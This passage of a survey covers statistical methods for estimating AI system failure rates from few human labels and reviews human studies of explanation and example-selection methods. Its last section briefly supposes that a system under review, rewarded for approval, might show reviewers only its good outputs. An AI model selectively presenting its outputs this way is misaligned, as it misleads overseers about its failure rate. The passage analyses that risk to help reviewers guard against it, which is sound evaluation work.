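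The weights are more complicated if the selector picks outputs one at a time and never picks the same one twice. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) uses a correction by Farquhar and colleagues for this case, the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE). They had shown that a plain average over outputs chosen this way is biased. According to the formula in *ProEval* (2026), if the reviewer reads M of N outputs, the result for the m-th pick has the weight

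1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1) · q) − 1)

where q is the probability of choosing that output from the N − m + 1 that remain. If all remaining outputs are equally likely, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is exactly 1. If the reviewer reads 100 of 10,000 outputs, and the first pick was twice as likely as the average output, its weight is about 0.5.

Such weights can make an estimate very unstable. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried LURE on models that write out their answers in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, and it did no better than random sampling. They used a smaller model's uncertainty to decide which of a larger model's answers to check. When the smaller model was confident about a question that was difficult for the larger model, the question was unlikely to be selected and had a very large weight if it was. A few such questions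 could dominate the estimate.

### Dividing the outputs into groups

Liu and colleagues instead used *stratified sampling*, which divides the collection into groups (strata), draws a random sample from each, and weights each group's result by the group's size. The reviewer in the worked case did the same. The estimate is unbiased however the groups are formed, as long as the reviewer reads at least one output from each.

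The grouping does affect precision, as does the number of reads per group. A rule by the statistician Jerzy Neyman gives the most precise split:

m_h ∝ N_h · σ_h

Here m_h is the number of outputs to read from group h, N_h is the size of the group, and σ_h is the standard deviation of the results within it. For a group with failure rate p, σ is √(p(1 − p)). In the worked case, σ is 0.5 for the flagged outputs and about 0.1 for the others. The best split of 100 reads is therefore about 5 flagged outputs and 95 unflagged ones, which gives an effective sample size of 137.

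Nobody knows σ_h before the review, so Liu and colleagues estimated it from the smaller model. They had this model answer each question ten times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Questions with ten matching answers formed one group, and the rest went into four groups of equal size by how much the answers varied. The number of labels for each group followed

m_h ∝ N_h · (√(p_h(1 − p_h)) + 0.75)

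where p_h is the average share of the ten answers that agreed with the most common one. The square root is never more than 0.5, so a question in the least certain group is at most 1.67 times as likely to be chosen as one in the most certain group. This caution limits the damage if the small model is a poor guide.

On average, the method needed 22.9% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision. The tests used three sets of text questions and one set of image questions, with models from the Qwen and GPT-5.4 families. All the questions had known correct answers, so the tests did not involve human graders, whose judgments might vary.

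### Letting a model score everything

Prediction-powered inference combines a model's scores for the whole collection with human judgments on a random subset. In its simplest form, the estimate is the model's average score for the collection plus the average correction from the subset, where each correction is the human score minus the model's score. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to calculate valid confidence intervals this way without any assumptions about the model.

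In the worked case, the classifier flags 100 of 10,000 outputs, so its average score is 1%. It wrongly flags 50 good outputs and misses 99 bad ones. If people checked every output, the average correction would be (99 − 50)/10,000 = 0.49%, raising the estimate from 1% to 1.49%. A reviewer can estimate this correction from the classifier's mistakes in a random sample of the outputs.

However, this can be less precise than ignoring the model. In the worked case, the correction varies slightly more from output to output than the human judgments do, so adding the classifier's scores makes the estimate very slightly worse. *PPI++* (2023) describes this weakness of the original method and solves it by adjusting how much the model's scores count. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, give the general formula:

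θ̂ = (λ/U) · Σ f(x_j) + (1/L) · Σ (y_j − λ · f(x_j))

The first sum covers the U outputs that only the model has scored, and the second covers the L outputs that a person has also judged. f(x_j) is the model's score and y_j is the person's. Setting λ to 0 removes the model's influence, and setting it to 1 gives the simple version. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased even if the model's scores are badly biased, as long as the outputs that people judged are a random sample. Analysts usually estimate the best λ from the same human labels, which can make the result look more precise than it is.

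When the model scores far more outputs than people do, the share of human labels saved is about the square of the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 0.5 saves about 25% of the labels, and one of 0.9 saves about 81%. In the worked case, the correlation between the flags and the true failures is about 0.4, the best λ is about 0.49, and the saving is about 16%. A model whose scores are negatively correlated with people's can save just as many labels, because λ can be negative.

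Gao and colleagues tested this by estimating differences in quality between translation systems, using 20 to 200 texts with human scores and 800 with only automatic scores. The combined method gave narrower confidence intervals than human scores alone, and its 95% intervals contained the true difference about 95% of the time. Intervals based only on scores from GEMBA, which uses a language model to rate translations, were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time.

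With few human labels, the usual statistical test for the combined method can produce too many false positives. Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test that was more reliable in their simulations, although it is less likely to detect a real difference. They also recommend comparing two systems on the same inputs. Using different inputs increased the variance of the combined estimate by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset.

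### Sending uncertain outputs to people more often

*Active statistical inference* uses the model's scores in the estimate and also to decide what people should read. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give each output its own probability π(x_i) of going to a person, which is higher if the model is less certain. The estimate is

θ̂ = (1/n) · Σ [ f(x_i) + (y_i − f(x_i)) · ξ_i / π(x_i) ]

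The sum covers all n outputs, and ξ_i is 1 if a person reads output i and 0 otherwise. Each output contributes the model's score, and if a person reads it, the formula adds the human correction divided by the probability of selection, π. If π is the same for every output, this is prediction-powered inference. The estimate is unbiased if every π is above zero, the selector draws at random according to these probabilities, and each model score does not depend on the human label used to correct it.

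The most precise estimate comes from setting π in proportion to the typical size of the model's error on similar outputs. Nobody knows this size in advance, so Zrnic and Candès used a substitute. When the model gives a probability p that an output is bad, they measure its uncertainty as

u = 2 · min(p, 1 − p)

which is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when the model is certain. They set π in proportion to u, scaled so that the expected number of reads fits the budget.

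To estimate Joe Biden's approval rate from a survey after the 2020 US election, the method needed over 85% fewer answers than a random sample without a model. Most of this reduction came from the model's predictions, since the method needed only about 25% fewer answers than prediction-powered inference with a random subset. In an analysis of age and income in census data, it needed over 60% fewer answers than prediction-powered inference. Both analyses used people's survey responses as labels, not judgments of an AI system.

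How well this works depends on the rule for converting uncertainty into a chance of selection. The table applies several such rules to the worked case, assuming the model correctly gives each flagged output a 50% chance of being bad and each unflagged output a 1% chance.

| How the selector spreads 100 reads | Flagged | Unflagged | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half from each group, weighted | 50 | 50 | 75 |
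| At random, without the model's scores | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| At random, with the best prediction-powered correction | 1 | 99 | 119 |
| In proportion to uncertainty | 34 | 66 | 100 |
| In proportion to the square root of uncertainty | 7 | 93 | 136 |
| Best possible split | 5 | 95 | 137 |

Selecting outputs in proportion to uncertainty removes the benefit of the model's scores here. It uses a third of the reads on the flagged 1% of outputs, although a few reads are enough to estimate that group's contribution. The typical error in the unflagged group is about a fifth of that in the flagged group, but its uncertainty score is only a fiftieth as high. Taking the square root of the scores changes their ratio to about a seventh, which is much closer to a fifth.

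In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) make a related criticism of the proportional rule. Their method, OPAL, learns a smooth curve that sets each case's probability of selection from its uncertainty, and it chooses the curve that should give the most precise result. When they used it to compare how common an enlarged heart was in chest X-rays of patients over and under 40, the effective sample size was nearly three times the number of labels collected. OPAL also accounts for group size, so it can send people more of a small group's cases when the aim is to compare two groups. A reviewer could use it to check whether a system fails more often for one kind of user than another.

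### When the model is confidently wrong

A model that underestimates its own errors can make an active estimate very inaccurate. Suppose its predicted error for an output is so low that a person has only a 0.1% chance of reviewing it. If the output is bad and is chosen for review, it counts as 1,000 failures and adds about 10 percentage points to the estimated failure rate for 10,000 outputs. If it isn't chosen, the estimate includes only the model's score for it. These errors cancel out over many repetitions of the review, but a reviewer normally does it once.

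Zrnic and Candès therefore mix the active rule with random sampling. If half of a 100-read budget goes to random sampling from 10,000 outputs, every output has at least a 0.5% chance of selection and no correction counts more than 200 times. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, developed a way to choose the mixture. Their preferred version multiplies powers of the two probabilities:

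π_mixed ∝ π_active^(1 − ρ) · π_random^ρ

At ρ = 0 the rule is fully active, and at ρ = 1 every output has the same chance of being selected. At ρ = 0.5, the rule is equivalent to the square-root rule in the table. To choose ρ, the method first estimates the size of the model's errors from some early human labels. It then picks the value that gives the most precise result in the worst case, allowing for some mistakes in those estimates.

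Li and colleagues tested this on texts that GPT-4o had labelled along with a stated confidence. The tasks were to estimate how many news articles leaned right, how many headlines contained misinformation, and how hedging affected the politeness of a request. GPT-4o was often overconfident, and the fully active rule often gave wide confidence intervals. The mixed rule was almost never worse than either random or fully active sampling, and sometimes much better than both. Its performance still depends on how much error in the estimates the analyst allows for, because allowing too little can leave it too close to the active rule and allowing too much makes it nearly random.

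### Checking whether a model judges as people do

Developers often use one language model as a judge to score another's outputs. Before they rely on the judge, they need to know how closely its scores agree with people's, which also requires human labels. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose which texts people should score to measure this agreement.

The method first has the judge and several other models score every text, and calculates the judge's average agreement with the other models. It then draws 20 random subsets, each with as many texts as people can score, and picks the one where this agreement is closest to its value across the whole collection. If the overall correlation is 0.70 and three subsets have correlations of 0.55, 0.69 and 0.82, it picks the one with 0.69. People score only the texts in that subset, and their agreement with the judge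 is the estimate for the whole collection.

Unell and colleagues' method deliberately gives up the guarantee of an unbiased estimate. They argue that an unbiased estimate from very few labels can vary so much that it is practically useless, and that a smaller total error matters more. Their method works if subsets that are typical of the judge's agreement with other models also tend to be typical of its agreement with people. If they don't, for example because the models share a preference that people lack, the selected subset may be no better than a random one, or even worse, and reviewers couldn't detect this from the models' scores.

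The tests used five language models as judges and 15 sets of human scores for stories, news summaries and medical texts, with 300 texts in each set. Each test made human scores available for 5 to 50 texts. Compared with random subsets, Metric Match reduced the average error by 18.7% and needed 32.5% fewer human scores for the same accuracy. The reduction in error ranged from 9.1% for Krippendorff's alpha to 26.7% for the intraclass correlation, both of which measure agreement between raters.

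Metric Match's advantage over random selection is much less certain in a single review. Its average error over 40 trials was lower than random selection's in 83.8% of comparisons, but its error was lower in only about 54% of individual trials. The table gives the share for individual trials.

| Texts scored by people | Krippendorff's alpha | Intraclass correlation | Spearman correlation | Kendall correlation |
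|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.4% | 64.1% | 58.0% | 57.5% |
| 25 | 51.1% | 55.4% | 56.0% | 55.5% |
| 50 | 46.5% | 48.4% | 52.8% | 50.9% |

In Unell and colleagues' figures for individual trials with 50 texts, random selection won more often than Metric Match on two of the four measures, although they write that Metric Match's win rate is above 50% for every budget and measure. Metric Match can still have a lower average error if it mainly avoids the most misleading subsets. It would then be most useful to someone who can get only a few expert scores.

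## Do selected examples help people judge a model correctly?

Selectors such as submodular pick are meant to help people understand a system, but they don't provide a representative sample of its behavior, as random selection does. Only experiments with people can show whether they improve understanding.

These experiments make three comparisons. The first, between selected and random examples, tests the selector. The second, between explained and unexplained outputs, tests the explanations but gives no evidence about which outputs to explain. The third, between faults that reviewers know to look for and faults they don't expect, tests whether a method would work in a real review, where nobody knows in advance what is wrong. Researchers often plant the fault themselves so that they know the right answer, but participants may or may not know it is there.

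### Choosing the better of two classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues tested submodular pick by asking people to choose between the two newsgroup classifiers described earlier. The right choice was the one trained without many of the misleading words. It scored lower on the ordinary test but was more accurate on the separate web pages.

The participants worked on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They had a basic knowledge of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each person saw six posts. For each post, they saw the two classifiers side by side, with up to six words that had influenced each one. They then chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. The researchers randomised the order of the posts and the side on which each classifier appeared.

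The researchers compared two ways of choosing posts, submodular pick and random selection. They also compared LIME with a simpler explainer that removes the most influential words one at a time until the classifier changes its answer. Each of the four combinations had 100 users. For this task, they changed submodular pick slightly to alternate between the two classifiers' explanations.

People in all four groups were good at identifying the better classifier. With either explainer, they did much better when submodular pick chose the posts than when the posts were chosen at random. They also did better with LIME than with the simpler explainer, whichever way the posts were chosen.

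This is good evidence for submodular pick because the comparison changes only how the examples were selected. But the task was easier than most reviews. Participants knew that one of the two classifiers was better, so a guess had a 50% chance of being right. A reviewer usually has one system and must decide whether it is good enough. All four groups also saw explanations, so the experiment does not show how people would have done with the posts alone.

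Random selection probably did fairly well because the fault was common. If "Posting" appeared in 22% of the posts people saw, as it did in the training posts, six random posts had about a 77% chance of including it at least once.

### Removing misleading words

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether people could repair the worse classifier. Ten online workers each saw ten posts, with ten influential words per post, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers then trained a new classifier for each worker without the marked words. They showed explanations of each new classifier to five more workers, which produced 50 classifiers, and a third round produced 250. They ran this process both with posts chosen by submodular pick and with posts chosen at random.

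Workers improved the classifier, and they improved it more when submodular pick chose the examples. The researchers measured the improvement on the web pages, which the workers did not know existed. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so three rounds took just under 11 minutes.

Over three rounds, workers removed an average of 200 words with submodular pick and 157 with random selection. Each round shows ten explanations of ten words, so workers can see at most 300 different words in three rounds. Randomly selected posts repeat more words, which leaves fewer new ones to remove. Submodular pick therefore probably does better at least partly because it avoids repetition, as its designers intended.

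The workers also largely agreed with each other. Of the 200 words removed with submodular pick, 174 were chosen by at least half of the workers, and 68 by all of them. However, the 250 final classifiers all build on the choices of the first ten workers, so they are not independent results.

This task also required less judgement than a review. Workers had to recognise that "Host" has nothing to do with religion, but they did not have to work out how much the classifier relied on it or whether the classifier was safe to use. The researchers retrained the classifier after each round, so deletions took effect even if the workers did not know why the words were there.

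### Similar examples and willingness to answer

Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *PROTOTEX*, also used random examples as the comparison in their study of ProtoTEx, the text classifier with built-in prototypes. They trained it to detect propaganda in sentences from news articles. ProtoTEx classifies a sentence by its distance from 20 learned prototypes, one of which represents sentences without propaganda. To explain a decision, it shows the training sentence closest to each of the five prototypes that influenced the decision most.

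The researchers collected 540 responses about 20 test sentences. The classifier had labeled ten of the sentences correctly and ten incorrectly, and participants knew it was wrong half the time. In one task, participants saw a sentence with five training examples and predicted whether the classifier had labeled the sentence propaganda. They could answer "definitely", "probably", "probably not", "definitely not" or "no idea".

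| Examples shown | Correct | No idea |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by ProtoTEx | 50% | 8% |
| Random | 43.3% | 23.3% |

Das and colleagues compare these results with a guessing rate of 40%, because two of the five options count as correct for any sentence. But someone who flipped a coin and never chose "no idea" would get 50%, since the classifier had called half of the sentences propaganda. Among people who gave an answer, about 54% were right with the chosen examples and 56% with random ones. The chosen examples therefore made people more willing to answer but did not make their answers more accurate.

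The gap in correct answers, 50% versus 43.3%, is also small. If the 540 responses were spread evenly over the study's six conditions, each condition had 90 responses and the gap was six correct answers.

Participants who saw the chosen examples correctly predicted 57% of the classifier's decisions when the classifier was right, but only 43% when it was wrong. The helpful examples in the Bayesian Teaching experiment had a similar weakness.

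In the other task, participants decided whether the sentence really contained propaganda. They were right 59% of the time with no examples but only 44% with random ones. They may have assumed that the random examples were related to the sentence. People can therefore do better with a selector's examples than with random ones and still do worse than with none, which a study that compares a selector only with random selection would not show.

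When the classifier was right half the time, people did better with the chosen examples than with random ones, but worse than with none. Das and colleagues recalculated the results for subsets of the responses in which the classifier was right more or less often. People who saw both its prediction and the examples reached 84% accuracy when it was always right, but only 26% when it was always wrong. Together, the examples and prediction draw people towards the classifier's answer. This can help someone who wants help identifying propaganda if the classifier is accurate, but not a reviewer who is looking for its mistakes.

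### Groups of errors that nobody planted

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested selectors on natural errors, which do not come with a list of misleading words. They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs and used two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, to find groups of similar photographs on which the network often failed. For comparison, they made groups of randomly chosen errors.

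The participants were 15 computer-science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 groups, four from each method, without knowing which method had produced each one. A group appeared as 20 photographs, with the network's failures marked in red. The student described the kind of photograph the network did badly on, such as "broccoli on pizza".

Johnson and colleagues then checked whether each description was true. They collected other photographs that matched it and calculated

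gap = accuracy on all photographs of the object − accuracy on photographs that match the description

A description counted as correct if the gap was at least 20 percentage points. The researchers set aside 44 of the 180 descriptions because they found fewer than 15 matching photographs for each.

| How the group was chosen | Correct descriptions | Photographs that matched the description, out of 20 |
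|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino was significantly better than random errors. The order of the three methods stayed the same when the researchers changed the 20-point threshold. The comparison is stricter than one with random outputs because the students in every condition saw mostly or only failures. It tests whether grouping errors helps more than finding them alone.

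The students found the groups from both algorithms easier to describe than random errors, but an easy description was no more likely to be correct. Among the algorithms' groups, 60% of descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions. The number of matching photographs was almost uncorrelated with whether a description was correct.

Suppose a detector finds the train in 70% of 1,000 photographs, and also in 70% of the 200 taken in snow, where it misses 60. An algorithm that looks for similar errors might show the reviewer 20 snowy photographs, including 15 of those 60 failures. The reviewer will probably conclude that snow confuses the detector, although it misses 30% of trains with or without snow. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the real algorithms mislead people in this way because they are designed to return groups with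 many errors.

Students also drew different conclusions from the same evidence. Three students saw each group. All three gave the same description for only 25% of the algorithms' groups, and each gave a different one for 30%.

Several students asked to see more than the 20 photographs. One wanted to retrieve others to "see how good my label (hypothesis) was". In the invented case, a random sample of 40 snowy photographs would contain about 12 misses, which would show that snow was not the problem. Johnson and colleagues also suggest tools to search for examples that contradict the reviewer's hypothesis, since most existing tools retrieve examples similar to those that support it.

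### What explanations add to the same examples

The best-known human test of LIME did not compare selectors. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

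Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course saw ten of the classifier's decisions. Eight were correct. In the other two, the classifier called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students answered questions, then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
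| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Three non-participants read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had identified snow. The change is large, but the study had no control group that looked at the photographs again without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, or become suspicious because the researchers asked the same questions again.

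The choice of photographs also made the fault easier to find. The classifier's two errors were on the photographs that broke the usual pairing of wolves with snow, and 12 students suspected snow before they saw any explanation. If all ten photographs had shown wolves on snow and huskies on grass, the classifier would have made no errors. The experiment therefore shows what explanations can add to a well-chosen set of examples, but not how a reviewer would get such a set.

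In a later experiment, reported in *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) compared two kinds of explanation with none. They argued that LIME's weights can mislead people because they don't show where else the explanation applies. If LIME gives "not" a positive weight in a review that says "not bad", a reader may expect "not" to have the same effect in "not good".

An anchor is a rule that is enough to fix the system's answer almost regardless of the rest of the input. For example, if a review contains both "not" and "bad", the classifier will almost always call it positive. To find a rule A for input x, the method creates altered inputs z that satisfy A and estimates

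precision(A) = share of those z for which f(z) = f(x)

It adds conditions to a rule until the rule's precision is, with high confidence, at least 95%. Among the rules that qualify, it selects the one that applies to the most inputs.

The participants were 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. They first saw ten decisions without explanations and predicted the system's answers to ten new cases. They then did the same after one explanation and again after two. Each student used LIME for one dataset and anchors for another. Students could answer "I don't know", and the researchers calculated precision only from the cases in which a student made a prediction. The paper calls the share of cases with a prediction "perceived coverage", which differs from the coverage score in submodular pick.

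One system predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other predicted whether a released prisoner would be arrested again.

| Explanations seen | Income: cases answered | Income: precision | Income: seconds per prediction | Rearrest: cases answered | Rearrest: precision | Rearrest: seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 54.8% | 29.8 | 63.5% | 83.1% | 35.7 |
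| One from LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 28.5 | 55.4% | 98.1% | 24.6 |
| One anchor | 43.1% | 100.0% | 13.0 | 24.6% | 97.8% | 14.4 |
| Two from LIME | 78.5% | 89.9% | 37.8 | 63.1% | 72.9% | 24.4 |
| Two anchors | 62.3% | 87.4% | 10.5 | 45.4% | 95.8% | 19.2 |

Anchors mainly helped people recognise when they did not know the answer. Without explanations, the students predicted about 44% of all the income cases correctly and 36% incorrectly, and left 20% unanswered. With one anchor, they predicted 43% correctly and none incorrectly, and left 57% unanswered. This is a clear improvement for a reviewer, because holding a false belief about a system can do more harm than admitting ignorance.

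Anchors were better on some measures but not others. With two explanations from LIME, the students predicted about 71% of all the income cases correctly and 8% incorrectly. With two anchors, they also got 8% wrong but only 54% right. On the rearrest cases, they got about 2% wrong with two anchors and 17% wrong with two explanations from LIME.

The students also answered questions about the behaviour of a visual question-answering system. For one picture, their precision was 61.5% without explanations, 57.5% with one explanation from LIME and 93.0% with one anchor. The LIME explanation increased the share of cases in which students gave an answer from 39.8% without explanations to 71.5%, but many of the extra answers were wrong.

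The round without explanations always came first, so practice may account for some of the improvement in later rounds. This doesn't affect the comparison of anchors with LIME in the same way, since both came after that round.

Ribeiro and colleagues adapted submodular pick to choose a set of anchors that together apply to as many cases as possible. In the rearrest data, a single anchor applied to 4.8% of cases on average, while ten anchors chosen this way applied to about half. They tested the selection method only with simulated users, so the students' results support anchors as explanations but don't show whether people learn more from a well-chosen set of them.

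### Faults that reviewers do not expect

Outside an experiment, nobody tells the reviewer that a fault exists. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested how much this matters. A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no connection to it, like "Posting" in the newsgroup data. The researchers planted three such patterns in images: a small text tag, a pair of stripes and a blurred background. They called a model faulty if adding the pattern to other images changed its answer to the associated class more than 85% of the time.

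The human study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They judged dog-breed classifiers, some of which were faulty. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious patterns. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

Some participants saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad marks the pixels that most affect an answer. TCAV measures how much an answer depends on a concept a person specifies, such as floppy ears. Influence functions rank the training images that most affected the model's answer. The table gives the median ratings.

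| What participants saw | No warning: sound model | No warning: faulty model | Warning: sound model | Warning: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked without a warning, because participants did not clearly reject the faulty models. With a warning, only participants who used TCAV rejected the faulty models.

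The medians also suggest that the explanations raised some doubt about the faulty model, although not enough for people to reject it. Without a warning, people who saw only predictions gave both models a median rating of 4, while those who used SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model one point below the sound one. With TCAV, the warning lowered both ratings by one point, so the gap stayed the same and people became more suspicious of the sound model too. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse and could hide smaller differences.

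Adebayo and colleagues also compared the explanations without human judges, on medical and dog images. SmoothGrad and three similar methods could highlight a visible tag or stripes in an image, but struggled with the blurred background. The methods also tended to highlight the tag even when the model did not rely on it, so a reviewer might reject a sound model.

These tests show why selection matters even when an explanation is good. To confirm that a model relies on a hospital tag, a reviewer needs an image that contains the tag and an explanation for the class associated with the tag. TCAV requires the reviewer to name the tag as a concept before testing it. With influence functions, the reviewer must start from an image with a tag and notice that the top-ranked training images also have tags. Someone who doesn't know about the tag has no reason to choose that image, class or concept.

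Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, defended the explanations, arguing that the automatic measures used by Adebayo and colleagues are hard to interpret. For example, one measure scored a perfect heatmap 1.000 and pure noise 0.965. Their method trains a classifier to tell from an explanation whether it came from a faulty model or a sound one. If the classifier's accuracy is no better than 50%, the explanation probably contains no useful information about the fault.

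For each planted pattern, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on images of simple shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations of the other 30. The table gives the range of accuracy across three patterns: a square, a stripe and noise.

| Kind of explanation | Accuracy of the trained classifier |
|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 72–83% |
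| Influential training examples | 80–89% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% |

The classifier sometimes succeeded even when the image did not contain the pattern and belonged to another class. Its accuracy with influential examples was 71% to 86% in those cases. Explanations can therefore contain evidence of a fault that the reviewer has not thought of.

But a classifier, not a person, did the judging in this test. It had learned from many explanations whose source it knew, while a reviewer normally has one model and no labelled examples of faulty ones. Cardozo and colleagues report that people often cannot perceive the evidence. Their results counter the claim that the explanations are uninformative, but do not contradict the finding about human reviewers.

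Experience with machine learning may not solve this problem. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) reports a study of data scientists who used a version of generalised additive models, which add up a separate effect for each feature, and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features. The researchers interviewed six people to identify common problems in their daily work, observed 11 data scientists using the tools to look for such problems, and then surveyed 197 people. According to Jude's (2020) summary of the paper, the data scientists tended to trust the tools too much.

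### Why the results conflict

The results conflict largely because participants had different tasks. The online workers who used LIME chose between two classifiers, so a slight preference for the better one was enough. Johnson's students had to name the fault themselves, and participants in Adebayo's study had to decide whether a model was good enough to recommend. The one-point gaps for SmoothGrad and TCAV in Adebayo's study would count as successes if people were scored on which model they rated higher, but they count as failures if people have to reject the faulty model.

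The faults also differed in how easily people could recognise them. The word "Posting" is an obviously odd reason to call someone an atheist, and snow is easy to name once an explanation highlights it. A blurred background is harder to recognise because there is no single patch to highlight. The object-detection study had no planted fault with a simple name, and a description that fitted the photographs could still be false.

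Success also depended on whether the examples contained the fault. The wolf test included two revealing mistakes, and "Posting" was common enough to appear in most random sets of six posts. A pattern that affects one image in 1,000 has about a 1% chance of appearing in ten random images. Selection could help much more with such rare patterns, but submodular pick may also leave them out if their total importance is low.

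Differences in expertise don't explain the conflict well. The online workers chose well between the newsgroup classifiers without any special knowledge of machine learning. Johnson's students had studied the subject, but they were wrong in about half of the descriptions that the researchers could check. The data scientists worked with such models professionally and still tended to trust their tools too much.

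The developers of LIME, anchors and ProtoTEx ran the studies that favoured their methods, and they chose the tasks. The object-detection study is a partial exception. Gregory Plumb, who helped develop PlaneSpot, co-wrote it, but the competing method, Domino, significantly beat random errors and PlaneSpot did not.

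## What if the system under review supplies the evidence?

Suppose a reviewer sees five outputs from a system, and all five are good. If the outputs were drawn at random, this would happen 59% of the time when 10% of the system's outputs are bad (0.9⁵), and 8% of the time when 40% are bad (0.6⁵). Five good outputs are therefore 7.6 times as likely at the lower failure rate. A reviewer who had thought the two rates equally likely should now be 88% sure of the lower one.

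Now suppose an advocate picked the five from a batch of 50. The advocate could be a vendor, or the system itself if its training rewarded it for approval. Even if 40% of outputs are bad, the batch will contain about 30 good ones, and the chance of fewer than five is below one in a trillion. The advocate can show five good outputs whether or not the system is that bad, so seeing them should not change the reviewer's mind. A reviewer who mistakes them for a random sample will still become 88% sure.

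| What the reviewer sees | Chance if 10% are bad | Chance if 40% are bad | Support for the better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five random outputs, all good | 59% | 8% | 7.6 to 1 |
| Five good outputs picked from 50 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1 to 1 |
| Forty good outputs picked from 50 | 99% | 0.2% | about 450 to 1 |

As the last row shows, an advocate's selection can be strong evidence if the reviewer demands enough outputs. But the reviewer must then read 40 outputs and be sure that the batch had only 50. An advocate with a batch of 500 could find 40 good outputs in either case.

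A single verified failure still proves that failures occur, whoever picked it, but it is weak evidence of how common they are. A critic who searches 50 outputs for a failure will find at least one 99.5% of the time if 10% of outputs are bad, and almost always if 40% are. To estimate the failure rate, the reviewer needs a random sample that neither side controls.

### Checking one claim out of several

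Economists have studied how a listener should treat evidence from someone who wants a particular decision. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) analyse a listener who has time to check only one claim. In one example, an employer wants to hire an applicant only if the applicant did well enough on average in two previous jobs. The applicant knows how both jobs went, but the employer can interview only one of the former employers.

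Suppose performance in each job is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the employer wants to hire if the two numbers add up to at least 1. An employer who ignores what the applicant says can do no better than check one job and hire if the result is at least 1/2. The employer then makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time. If the applicant chooses which job to check, and the employer hires only if the result is at least 2/3, the share of wrong decisions falls to a sixth. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule does better.

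Letting applicants choose the job helps only if the employer also raises the threshold. If they needed only 1/2, the employer would again be wrong a quarter of the time, because many applicants with one good job and one bad one would pass. With a threshold of 2/3, the employer still wrongly accepts an applicant with 0.7 and 0.1 and wrongly rejects one with 0.6 and 0.6. A reviewer can likewise let a system choose which output to show, but should hold that output to a higher standard than a randomly chosen one.

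In other cases, the listener does best by letting the speaker make claims and then checking one at random. Suppose there are three facts, each equally likely to be true or false, and the listener should accept if at least two are true. The speaker names two facts as true, and the listener checks one of them at random. A speaker with only one true fact must make a false claim, which the listener catches half the time. The listener is wrong in 3/16 of cases (19%), compared with 25% for the best rule that doesn't use chance.

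No rule removes all the errors. Suppose the employer should hire only people who did well in both jobs. An applicant who did well in only one can make the same claims as someone who did well in both, and will pass if the employer checks that job. Glazer and Rubinstein show that the error probabilities for the three applicants (one who did well in both jobs, one in only the first, and one in only the second) always add up to at least 1.

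These results hold only if the listener knows how likely each combination of facts is and the speaker can't falsify a fact the listener checks. The listener can't assume a speaker will always show the strongest evidence. In a related model in *Selected Facts*, the speaker sometimes reveals a weaker fact in the equilibrium that is best for the speaker, so the speaker's case may be better than it looks.

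Letting the other party choose the test can also help the listener. *Information transmission in persuasion models* (2024) describes a firm that asks job applicants to pick one of several evaluation tracks, including one for people with better technical skills. Under certain conditions, offering the choice raises the firm's expected payoff.

### When the best examples are informative

In the opening calculation, outputs were only good or bad, so the best five looked the same whichever failure rate was true. If outputs have finer grades, a reviewer can learn more from examples an advocate chose than from a random sample of the same size. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, worked out when this happens.

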